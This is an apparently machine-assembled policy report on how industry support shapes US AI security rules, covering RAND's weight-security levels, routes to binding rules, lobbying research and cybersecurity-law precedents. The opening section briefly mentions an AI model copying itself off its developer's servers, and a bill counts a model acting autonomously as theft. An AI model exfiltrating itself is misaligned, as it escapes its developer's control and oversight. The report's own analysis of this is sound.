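# Industry Support as a Lever for AI Security Policy

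## What AI security proposals ask for and whose support they need

AI security means protecting AI models, AI chips and computing power from theft, smuggling and hostile use. Its methods come from computer security and export control. It overlaps with AI safety, which deals with harm from a model's own behaviour. For example, a model that copies itself off its developer's servers is both a safety failure and a security breach.

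In the United States, private companies train the leading models, design the chips and run most of the data centres. To get these protected, the government has to persuade the companies or compel them. Compelling them requires action by a legislature, an agency or the president, and the companies can argue their case to each of these. Industry buy-in is a company's acceptance of a proposal, which can range from dropping its opposition to helping carry out the rule. The value of buy-in depends on what the proposal would require the company to do and who has the power to block it.

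### What the proposals protect

The most concentrated target is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model cheaply and without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, put the computing cost of running a frontier model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. Proposals in this group would have a developer restrict access to the weights, encrypt them, screen staff, report thefts and hire outsiders to attempt break-ins. S.4656, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department, and its definition of theft includes cases in which a model acts autonomously. Most of the burden of these measures falls on the developer, which has to spend money and accept slower research.

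A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, an outsider asks a model many questions and trains a cheaper one on the answers. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a measure under which the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would help companies defend themselves. Few measures would be easier for developers to support, because government would do much of the work and developers would get the benefit.

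Chip policies put the burden on the seller. Export controls ban the sale of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to certain countries or require a license for it, and some newer proposals would also have chip makers track where their products end up. The cost is lost revenue, and little of it falls on developers that only buy chips.

A customer who cannot legally buy the chips may still be able to rent them over the internet. Customer identification rules should close this gap by requiring cloud providers to verify who rents their computers. Providers would pay for the checks and might lose customers who dislike them. Google, a cloud provider as well as a developer, told the White House in 2025 that new export rules should avoid "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", according to a roundup of industry comments in Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

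Other proposals address models that haven't been stolen but that a customer could use to break into networks or make weapons. These would require developers to test the model, give government evaluators access before release, report dangerous abilities, and keep a means of switching the model off. The bills of 2026 go as far as letting the Department of Homeland Security order an emergency shutdown (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026) and, in a Senate draft, letting the federal government keep an unsafe model off the market (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Testing costs money, but delay is probably the greater burden on developers, since a rival may release first.

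### RAND's five security levels

A proposal to secure model weights is vague unless it specifies which attackers to defend against. Most of the field now uses the vocabulary from RAND's 2024 report to do this. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level (SL) is the protection a system needs against the corresponding class of attacker, and it includes the protections of all lower levels.

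| Level | Example of an attacker it should stop | Examples of what the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making a moderate, opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | A disgruntled employee or a criminal hacking syndicate | Access to weights only through a restricted interface; two independent layers of defence |
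| SL4 | A foreign intelligence agency on a standard operation, of which it can run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | A leading cyber power on one of its few top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about SL4 and SL5, and most of all about measures that would reduce productivity. Some insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND judged that companies could not reach SL5 in 2024 and expected them to need help from the national security agencies to get there. A rule requiring SL2 would mandate measures that company security staff already accept. If lawmakers had required SL5 in 2024, they would have had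 no agreed set of measures to mandate, and the products needed to comply were not on the market.

RAND intended the levels as a guide and explicitly not as a compliance regime. Developers have since used them as a benchmark in their voluntary safety frameworks, which promise precautions as models grow more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that sets protection at about SL2 even for models that could greatly help cyber-attackers. The developer argues that defenders can adapt after a leak, so the benefit of higher levels probably doesn't justify the harm to innovation. But it concedes in the same passage that well-resourced states might want such a model, and SL2 by definition does not stop a well-resourced state. A company that cites RAND's scale therefore commits to fairly little unless it also specifies a level.

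Work on the top security level, SL5, has moved from describing it to specifying what it requires. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March 2026, supplements NIST's existing catalogue of security controls. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft starts with the measures that take longest (buildings, hardware, staff vetting), so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and activate it within six months of deciding to. Developers would also need help from more companies, including chip makers. Some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor, and commercial chip makers do not plan for physical attacks on their hardware. Developers would have to press for changes years ahead, while the next chips are still being designed.

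RAND has extended the scheme beyond weights to research know-how, which is harder to protect because a short conversation can give it away. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out five parallel levels. At the top two, a company might have to restrict remote work, travel and ordinary communication among its researchers. A laboratory seems unlikely to volunteer for that if its competitors do not.

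### Routes to a binding rule

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal. Companies formally hold no veto points, but they matter because they can persuade or alarm the people who do.

A standalone bill faces the most obstacles. A committee chair can decline to take it up, and House leaders can keep it off the floor. In the Senate, most bills need either 60 of 100 votes to end debate or the consent of every senator. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) judged a federal AI standard unlikely that year. In September, Mills's *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026) surveyed the main proposals, including a new bill to require National Security Agency (NSA)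 review of powerful models, and found that none had come to a floor vote.

The annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, offers a way round some of these obstacles. Congress passes it every year, so members attach other measures to it. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has whole divisions on water projects and forests. A provision can enter in a subcommittee draft, in full committee or on the floor, and can be dropped at any of those stages. The hardest stage comes late, when a few leaders negotiate a final text from the House and Senate versions. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate committee had passed their versions by mid-October. That same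 month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to four people, the chairmen and senior minority members of the two armed services committees. Party leaders can also strike a provision at this stage, and in practice so can the committees that normally handle its subject. Three chip export measures remained in the negotiated text, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) in *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, with final votes still to come on 9 December.

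A proposal that becomes law does not always bind companies. The previous year's defence act, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), tells the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft by nation states, but companies do not have to follow it. Another section orders security requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that these will bind contractors only once the department writes them into its procurement rules. Companies therefore get a second chance to argue their case, this time to the department instead of Congress.

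That second stage is agency rulemaking. The agency needs authority from an existing statute. It normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the serious ones and sends the result to the White House for review. The agency's head or the White House can stop the rule at that point, a court can strike it down later, and a new administration can withdraw it. But the law exempts export controls from the usual comment procedure. Mills reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos and Fable, or to give its foreign employees access to them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Commerce had imposed the controls without a legislative vote or public comment, and it lifted them on 30 June after negotiation over safeguards.

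An executive order essentially needs the approval of one person, the president, though it has to get past advisers first. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft, which the White House rejected, allowed 90 days, and that some industry officials had wanted 14. Under the signed order, the model-access section also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot impose new duties on companies without statutory authority, and the next president can revoke it.

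State law needs a majority in each chamber (Nebraska has only one) and a governor's signature. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that, starting in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to protect model weights against theft and tampering, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Unlike federal laws, state laws can be overridden by Congress (preemption) and challenged in court with the federal government's help. The Justice Department, for example, joined a suit by the developer xAI against a Colorado AI law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Colorado's legislature replaced its original AI act with a narrower one in May 2026.

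### Degrees of buy-in, and whose counts

Between a company that fights a rule and one that helps run it lie several positions, and reports of "industry support" often leave open which one they mean. In rising order of involvement:

1. Silence. The company takes no position, and officials have to guess.
2. Dropped opposition. It stops lobbying against the proposal, perhaps after an amendment.
3. Private assurance. Its representatives tell legislative or agency staff that the company can live with the text, without saying so in public.
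4. Public endorsement, in a letter, testimony or statement that names the proposal.
5. Help with drafting, where its engineers and lawyers supply definitions, thresholds and workable deadlines.
6. Help with carrying out the rule, for instance by giving government testers access or building the system that checks customers.

The scale measures what a company does, not how strong a rule it wants. A firm may help with a draft in order to shrink it. Firms also skip steps on the scale. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, but says that being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole document. A company can also endorse an aim without endorsing a particular text. Both OpenAI and Anthropic could truthfully say that they supported federal work on AI security in their 2025 comments to the White House, but Just Security found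 that they proposed different things. Anthropic wanted statutory authority for the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership that the same institute might run.

Whose support a proposal needs depends on who would have to comply with it. Rules on weights and on misuse need the support of frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which also have most of the technical knowledge needed to draft them. Cloud providers matter for rules on weights too, because they often own the buildings where the weights are stored. Customer identification rules need the support of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Chip rules need the support of Nvidia, its competitors and the makers of chip-making equipment. A developer's endorsement may help with chip rules, but the developer gives up little by offering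 it, and legislators can see that. Google belongs to nearly all of these groups, as a developer, a cloud provider and a designer of its own AI chips, so a proposal that suits one part of the company may well hurt another.

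## How company support changes a proposal's chances

Opponents can stop a proposal by winning at any one of the veto points it must pass. Company support can improve its chances in four ways. It can remove someone's reason for blocking the measure, supply expertise and labour to the legislators who want it, reassure undecided officials that firms could comply, and make the finished rule easier to enforce. Political scientists have tested parts of this account on thousands of American policy proposals and found that lobbying achieves less than people commonly assume.

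### Removing a veto

A committee chair may never schedule a vote on a bill after hearing that it would eliminate local jobs or that a large employer intends to fight it. The chair rarely has to defend that choice in public, since nothing visibly happens. If the employer drops its objection, even without endorsing the bill, the chair has one less reason to hold it back.

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much company support can matter. Suppose a bill faces four independent veto points (a committee chair, the House leadership, the Senate and the president) and has a 60% chance of getting past each. Its chance of becoming law is the product of those four chances, or about 13%.

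| Situation | Calculation | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| 60% at every stage | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 13% |
| Endorsements raise every stage to 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 24% |
| A hostile chair at 10%, the rest at 60% | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 2% |
| A hostile chair at 10%, the rest at 70% | 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 3% |
| A hostile chair at 10%, the rest certain | 0.1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 10% |

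Broad endorsement nearly doubles the bill's chances if nobody is determined to stop it. Without endorsements, one hostile chair cuts those chances from 13% to 2%, and endorsements elsewhere achieve very little while the chair stays hostile. Even if the bill were certain to pass the other three stages, its overall chance would be only 10%. Restoring its chance of getting past the chair to 60% would bring the overall chance to 13% with no endorsements at all, so removing one opponent can help more than gaining many endorsements.

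The same company often lobbies at every veto point, so the outcomes at those points are not independent. Suppose an industry is equally likely to stay quiet or to fight, and a bill has an 80% chance of passing each stage if the industry stays quiet and a 40% chance if it fights. The average chance at each stage is still 60%, but the bill passes all four stages 41% of the time when the industry stays quiet and 3% of the time when it fights. The industry's decision therefore matters even more than the table shows. It matters less if supporters have a second route, such as attaching the measure to the defence bill, because they then depend less on the hostile chair.

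### Supplying expertise and labour

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, began by asking why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. This makes little sense if a lobbyist's job is to change minds, and buying votes doesn't seem to explain it either. One careful study of farm groups' campaign donations implied a price of about $180 a vote during debate on the 1985 farm bill, so low that, as Hall and Deardorff remark, legislators were more or less giving their votes away.

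Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists increase what a friendly legislator can get done. Someone has to draft a bill, negotiate amendments, count votes and persuade colleagues, and a legislator who cares about several issues has staff time for only a few of them. A lobbyist specialises in one or two issues and can supply policy analysis, political intelligence and labour. The legislator's views stay the same, but the office has more capacity to act on them. Hall and Deardorff call this help a legislative subsidy.

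Hall and Deardorff compare two forms of lobbying support. In a simple grant, the lobbyist hands over finished work. If an office that spends a fifth of its effort on AI security receives ten free hours of research on the subject, it can move its own staff to other issues, so under the model's assumptions the net gain for AI security is only about two hours. In a matching grant, the lobbyist helps only as the office does its own work, for example when a company engineer sits down with a staff member to write an amendment. Each staff hour on the issue then produces more, which gives the office a reason to spend more hours on it. They think the matching grant is closer to how lobbying works.

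Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most. Among equally keen allies, they expect lobbyists to prefer the most productive, such as committee leaders, who have professional staff and some control over the agenda. They also predict that lobbyists will rarely approach undecided legislators. Persuasion makes sense when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt, but Hall and Deardorff argue that these three conditions seldom hold together.

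The theory fits AI security well because frontier developers employ people who could set a computing threshold that covers frontier models and leaves out university research, and few congressional offices do. But the subsidy works only if some legislator already wants the bill. Hall and Deardorff also concede that a legislator can't simply trust a company's help when the two share an aim but disagree about the details.

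Hall and Deardorff offered a theory and cited existing evidence that fits it, but collected no new data. But if they are right, studies that look for influence in votes will miss much of it, because the effect appears earlier, when legislators choose which bills to work on and how hard.

### Signalling that a rule is workable

Companies often object that they could not comply with a proposed rule, and legislators usually have no way to check. An endorsement from a company that would have to comply is evidence against that objection. The evidence is weaker if the company would likely have endorsed the rule even if it were unworkable.

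A legislator might think a rule has a 50% chance of being workable (the figures are again illustrative). If the company would endorse a workable rule 60% of the time and an unworkable one 10% of the time, its endorsement should raise the legislator's confidence to 86%. If the company would profit from the rule either way and would instead endorse an unworkable one 50% of the time, its endorsement should raise that confidence only to 55%. American chip buyers who back the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put them ahead of Chinese customers, are closer to the second case, since chip makers would bear most of the burden.

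*Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging how credible a coalition is and paying less attention to the content of its claims. If so, who signs a coalition's letter matters more than the letter's argument.

A committee chair wants to know whether a bill can pass, as well as whether companies can comply with it. Committee time is scarce, and time spent on a bill that fails in a floor vote is wasted. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017) argues that chairs therefore look at who supports a bill. Organisations from many industries and causes have ties to many districts, so their joint support suggests that a wide range of legislators could vote for the bill.

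Lorenz gives an example in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal Barack Obama's health care law, then passed a tax cut. The health bill's opponents represented a much more diverse set of interests than its supporters did. The tax bill's opponents outnumbered its supporters but were less diverse. Two bills are too few to establish a pattern, so Lorenz tested the idea on several thousand bills.

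### Easing enforcement

Companies that lose in Congress can still fight the agency that writes and enforces the rule. They can file hostile comments, sue, comply as slowly as the law allows, or ask friendly legislators to pressure the agency. Hall and Miler apply the subsidy theory to the last tactic. Legislators have limited capacity and little incentive to challenge an agency's decisions, yet they often try. Hall and Miler argue that lobbyists make this possible by doing much of the work. An agency that ignores such challenges risks investigations or sanctions that would damage its reputation.

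A company that accepted the law has less reason to do any of this. It may also help in ways an agency can't easily compel. The developer will often be the first to know that someone has copied a model's weights, and a cloud provider sees who rents its computers long before any official does. Rules on theft reports and customer identification both rely on that knowledge. An agency can fine a company for hiding an incident only if it learns of the incident.

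Ease of enforcement can also affect the earlier stages, since legislators may hesitate to spend time on a law they expect to be tied up in court for years. But ease of enforcement isn't always a good sign, because companies won't resist a rule that only requires what they already do, and such a rule changes nothing.

### What studies of lobbying have found

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the broadest test of who wins in Washington. The researchers wanted a fair sample of what lobbyists work on, including the many issues that never make the news. They drew organisations from federal disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to the fees of social workers in nursing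 homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, grouped the participants by shared goal into 214 "sides", and followed every issue for about four years.

Baumgartner and colleagues found that existing policy still stood on almost seven in ten of the issues they studied after two years, and on six in ten after four years. They also compared each side's lobbyists, donations, members and other resources with those of its opponents, and found that an advantage helped modestly. For a side that wanted change, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile on this measure raised the estimated chance of success within two years from 17% to 32%. After four years they could no longer detect the effect. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain under 5% of the difference between successful and failed efforts.

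The president's position mattered far more. The estimated chance of policy change within two years was 24% when the administration was not defending existing policy and 6% when it was. A side that wanted to keep existing policy had an 88% chance of succeeding if the administration was not pushing for change and a 29% chance if it was. This fits the veto mechanism, but the opponent who matters most is the president, and no company can make the White House withdraw an objection it holds for its own reasons.

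Other results suggest that collecting endorsements may not help a proposal much. The number of advocates on a side was only weakly linked to success, and the link could not be distinguished from chance. Having members of *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies on a side did not help either. The presence of organised groups on the other side also did not predict the outcome well, which is evidence against the idea that removing corporate opposition is decisive.

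Baumgartner and colleagues argue that resources seem to matter little because a powerful coalition for change tends to provoke a powerful coalition against it, and the two cancel out. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 of the 98 issues. Policy changed on five of the twelve issues where those seeking change had the advantage, and on one of the seven where defenders of existing policy had it. These are small numbers, but they suggest that industry support helps most if it leaves the other side without a strong sponsor.

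Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a stronger conclusion about interest groups in 2014. They checked whether 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002 took effect within four years, and estimated the separate influence of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups. They measured the groups' position by counting major lobbies for and against each proposal on a logarithmic scale, so that a second supporter counts for more than an eleventh. With citizens' opinions held neutral, a proposal had a 16% chance of taking effect within four years when five groups strongly opposed it and none supported it, and a 47% chance when groups strongly favoured it. Among the proposals on which any group took a side, most of the groups that did so opposed change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%.

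The study became famous for another result, that average citizens have almost no influence of their own. Bashir (2015) disputed this result because the opinions of average and affluent Americans are so similar (a correlation of 0.78 even after correction for measurement error) that their effects are hard to separate statistically. He simulated data in which average citizens had more than half the influence of the affluent, and Gilens and Page's method still estimated average citizens' influence at essentially zero in over a fifth of the trials.

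Bashir's simulation barely weakens the estimate for interest groups, whose positions hardly correlate with those of average or affluent citizens. But he also notes that the whole model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and that 23% of changes went through when neither group of citizens favoured them. Interest groups seem to affect a proposal's chances, but most of what determines the outcome is outside the model.

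Smith (2000), in *American Business and Political Power*, concluded that united business loses in Congress unless the public supports it. According to Gilens and Page, he took 2,364 issues over four decades on which business was united and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had taken a public stand, and examined what correlated with the Chamber's good and bad years in Congress. The issues that unite companies, such as taxes and air pollution, also get the most media coverage, and voters who follow an issue can punish legislators who side against them.

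The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the opposite situation, issues that hardly anyone follows. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, he compared the rules on hostile company takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect jobs and whole industries, but the public rarely pays attention to them, and parties and legislatures mostly stay out. He concludes in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." One reason, according to *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, the introduction to a later collection on his theory, is that governments need companies' expertise to understand complex and technical matters.

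Much of AI security is quiet in this sense. A dispute over how many independent layers of defence should surround a server will not decide an election, so companies' technical advice should carry a lot of weight. A proposal to let the government shut down a popular AI model would be noisier, and a company's view might count for less. But quiet issues don't always favour business. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, points out that specialist officials also have the most power when few people are watching, and can use their own expertise to resist companies. An agency with good engineers therefore depends less on industry support.

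Lorenz's data are most directly relevant to deciding which endorsements to seek. He took the positions of over 13,000 organisations on bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014, and examined what distinguished the bills that a committee acted on. His main models cover 4,757 bills. For each bill, he measured the number of organisations on either side, the campaign money their industries gave, and how many of 430 listed industries and causes they represented.

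Bills were more likely to receive committee action when their supporters were more diverse relative to their opponents. Moving from one standard deviation below average to one above on this measure was associated with a 9.3% increase in the probability of action. The same move in the net number of supporting organisations was associated with a 10.8% decrease. Campaign money had no clear association with committee action, even though Lorenz measured it in steps large enough to give every member of Congress the maximum donation from one political action committee. The link with diversity was strongest for the majority party's bills and under divided government, when chairs have most reason to worry about whether a bill can pass.

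But any one endorsement has a very small effect. An increase of two standard deviations means about 18 more industries or causes. Lorenz's coefficients imply that adding one organisation from a new industry raises the odds of committee action by about 2%, provided supporters already outnumber opponents. Adding one from an industry already on the list lowers the odds by about 1%. The odds of committee action are about twelve times as high for a majority-party sponsor who sits on the committee as for a minority-party sponsor who does not. A joint letter from several frontier developers would probably count as support from one industry, so a letter from one developer, a hospital association and a bank might help more.

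Something similar seems to hold once a proposal reaches an agency. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) studied comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions with many different types of organisation, but not those of coalitions dominated by business. So a purely corporate coalition has no special advantage at this stage, even if its members know the technology well.

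### Companies also pick likely winners

All these studies compare proposals that had support with proposals that lacked it, and companies don't choose at random what to support. A company gains little by endorsing a bill that won't pass, while endorsing one that will pass anyway has little downside and builds goodwill with the people who will write the details. Endorsed bills may therefore do better even if endorsements have no effect.

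Bills that companies endorse can pass more often than others even if the endorsements have no effect, because companies may favor bills that already had a better chance. In a hypothetical set of 100 bills, 50 have a 40% chance of passing and 50 have a 10% chance, whatever companies do. Companies can tell the two groups apart fairly well, and endorse 30 of the likelier bills and five of the less likely ones. On average, about 36% of the endorsed bills will pass, against 19% of the rest. An observer who compared these rates would wrongly conclude that company support nearly doubles a bill's chances.

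Gilens and Page raise the same objection to judging the Chamber of Commerce by its success rate, which would work only if the Chamber's decision to take a stand didn't depend on whether it expected to win. Their own method accounts for public opinion, which removes part of the problem, but not the part that comes from lobbyists' inside knowledge of a bill's prospects. Lorenz faces a related difficulty, because bills that advance attract more lobbying. He controls for the total number of groups involved and argues that groups that join late are unlikely to be both more varied and consistently in favour. This is plausible, but he has no direct evidence for it.

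The raw figures could also understate the value of support rather than overstate it. Companies may put most effort into bills that are in trouble, as Hall and Deardorff suggest, so lobbying would be associated with failure even if it helps. The figures could understate the effect of opposition too, because companies have little reason to fight a bill that is already certain to fail, and the bills they do oppose are therefore more likely to pass.

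Companies also often give their support in exchange for changes to the text, so the bill that passes with their support differs from the one they opposed. This makes it hard to separate the effect of their support from the effect of the changes. The best evidence would be a case in which a company changed its position while the text and the politics stayed the same, but such cases are rare. The next best approach is to follow one field of policy over several years and see which changes to the text led companies to support a bill, and what happened afterwards.

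### American cybersecurity laws, 2012 to 2022

Cybersecurity is the closest precedent for AI security. Private companies own most of the systems, the attackers include foreign states, and Congress argued for about a decade over how much it could ask of the owners.

The Cybersecurity Act of 2012 began as a bill to let the Department of Homeland Security set security requirements for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. The Chamber of Commerce opposed it as costly regulation. In July the sponsors, led by the independent senator Joe Lieberman and the Republican Susan Collins, replaced the requirements with voluntary standards and offered companies that met them some protection from lawsuits. The Chamber still opposed the bill, arguing that agencies would eventually make the standards compulsory. President Obama and the head of the NSA supported it. A majority of senators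 voted to end debate on the bill, 52 to 46 in August and 51 to 47 in November, but ending debate required 60 votes.

The bill had a majority in the Senate and a willing president, but it died at the one stage where a minority could stop it, as the veto mechanism predicts. It is harder to say how much the Chamber contributed, because several Republican senators had a rival bill and the two parties were also arguing over which amendments the Senate would consider. The Chamber gave senators a respectable reason to vote no, but some would have done so without it. The episode also shows that concessions do not always win support. By July the sponsors had given up the compulsory standards that companies disliked most, but the Chamber still opposed the bill because it did not trust the voluntary ones to stay voluntary.

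Obama then chose the option that the fewest actors could block. In February 2013 he signed an executive order directing NIST to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework. NIST developed it in open workshops with companies and published it a year later, and the Chamber later promoted it to its members. Companies could contribute their expertise with less fear of helping to write a binding rule.

Meanwhile, in 2012 and again in 2013, the House had passed a different kind of bill, which would let companies share information about attacks with each other and with the government. Business groups broadly supported it from the start, but privacy groups feared that companies would hand over customers' personal data. Industry support could not overcome the president's opposition. The White House threatened a veto both times, and the Senate did not take the bill up.

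A revised version, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, passed the Senate by 74 votes to 21 in October 2015 and became law that December as part of a large spending bill. It protects companies from lawsuits when they monitor their networks and share information in line with the act. It also shields such sharing from antitrust law, and sharing is voluntary. By then the White House supported the bill, after changes to the privacy provisions and a run of major breaches, including the theft of millions of federal personnel records. The bill became law despite opposition from Apple, Dropbox and Twitter on privacy grounds.

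Industry support probably helped the 2015 bill through the Senate, but the Chamber's support can't be assumed to explain the different outcomes in 2012 and 2015, because the bills themselves differed. The 2012 bill was meant to get companies to meet security standards, while the 2015 bill offered them legal protection and required nothing in return. Companies supported the 2015 bill because it put so little burden on them. Advocates who wanted actual standards for power grids did not get them from Congress in either year.

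The act's later history shows again that a single committee chair can block a measure that business supports. Congress had set the act to expire at the end of September 2025, and business groups wanted it renewed. The Republican Rand Paul, by then chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, blocked a long-term extension. A short-term extension was attached to a spending bill that stalled in the fight over a government shutdown, and the law lapsed. Congress revived it in November with another temporary spending measure.

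The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is a better test, because it does impose a duty. The subject had become urgent after investigators discovered in December 2020 that Russian spies had entered federal agencies through SolarWinds software, and after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021. A July 2021 Senate bill would have required companies to report incidents within 24 hours, and those that didn't could have been fined up to 0.5% of annual revenue per day. Trade associations objected that companies often don't know within a day what has happened, and asked for at least 72 hours and no fines.

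The final law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It replaces the fines with subpoenas and, if a company ignores those, a civil lawsuit. It also limits the use of a company's report against it in court or by regulators. The expertise mechanism seems to have worked roughly as Hall and Deardorff describe. Legislators already wanted a reporting duty, and companies that handle incidents every week helped them set a practical deadline. Their help also made the law milder. A longer deadline makes reports more accurate, but removing the fines mainly benefits the companies.

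Even then the measure did not pass easily. Its sponsors tried to attach it to the defence bill in late 2021, but the final text left it out because a dispute over which businesses would have to report ransom payments lasted too long. The Senate approved it without opposition on 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and it became law two weeks later as part of a spending bill. Congress passed it despite the Justice Department's public objection that reports would not go directly to the FBI. Companies' acceptance had removed one obstacle, but fear of Russian cyber-attacks probably helped the measure pass at least as much.

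The law let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide which organisations must report, and the agency's draft rule, published in April 2024, covered about 316,000 of them. Trade associations had accepted the idea of a reporting law, which made it easier for Congress to pass one, but they complained that the draft rule covered far too many organisations. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

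## Why a company would support rules that bind it

A company judges a rule against what it expects to happen without it. The alternative may be a harsher rule. For example, the trade associations that accepted a cyber-incident reporting law in 2022 had first faced a much harsher Senate bill. The alternative may also be that a competitor spends less on security and releases its model first. Companies can have several motives for supporting a binding rule, and each applies only under certain conditions.

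### Avoiding something worse

Suppose a strict rule would cost a developer $100 million and a mild one $20 million, and passing the mild one would take the strict one off the agenda. The developer should back the mild rule if it thinks the strict one has more than a 20% chance of passing, and fight both if the chance is lower. It will therefore stop supporting the mild rule once the strict one is no longer a serious threat. The Chamber of Commerce had little reason to compromise in 2012, since opponents of that year's cybersecurity bill needed only 41 of 100 senators to block it.

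A company may also back a rule because it wants certainty about what it will have to do. When the Commerce Department demanded export licences for two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic had to switch them off at short notice. A statute with published criteria would have let it prepare. But the rule has to be more predictable than what it replaces. The 2022 reporting law gave companies little certainty about who must report, because it left that decision to an agency. A clear permission provides certainty just as well as a clear duty, so wanting certainty doesn't give a company a reason to prefer strong rules to weak ones. The desire for certainty also explains why companies that accept a federal standard often ask Congress to override state laws.

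### A common floor

Security spending is hard to sustain when competitors can skip it. Suppose extra protection against model theft is worth $100 million to a developer but delays a model's release by a month. The delay costs the developer $50 million if its rival also waits and $400 million if the rival doesn't. The developer won't wait on its own, but it gains $50 million from a rule that makes both companies wait. A developer can therefore sincerely support a rule that requires something it wouldn't do voluntarily.

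According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, Anthropic has similarly written that it would expect to slow or pause frontier development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification matters because a minimum standard is useless if a rival can secretly ignore it.

The rule also has to bind the company's main rivals. American law doesn't bind Chinese developers, and the smaller the American lead over them, the less delay a domestic rule can impose before American companies oppose it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. He put the American lead at four to six months, down from 12 to 18, and attributed part of the decline to distillation. A rule that delayed every American release by a month would use up a sixth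 to a quarter of that lead.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain why in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit immediately, even if they stay in business, because they have to charge more. If it instead cuts prices to drive them out, it loses money at once and may never recover it. Roughly, the firm gains from higher costs if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does. In a well-known American case, small coal mines alleged in court that large operators had agreed with the miners' union on high wages across the industry. The large mines could bear these wages more easily because they were more mechanised and used less labour per ton.

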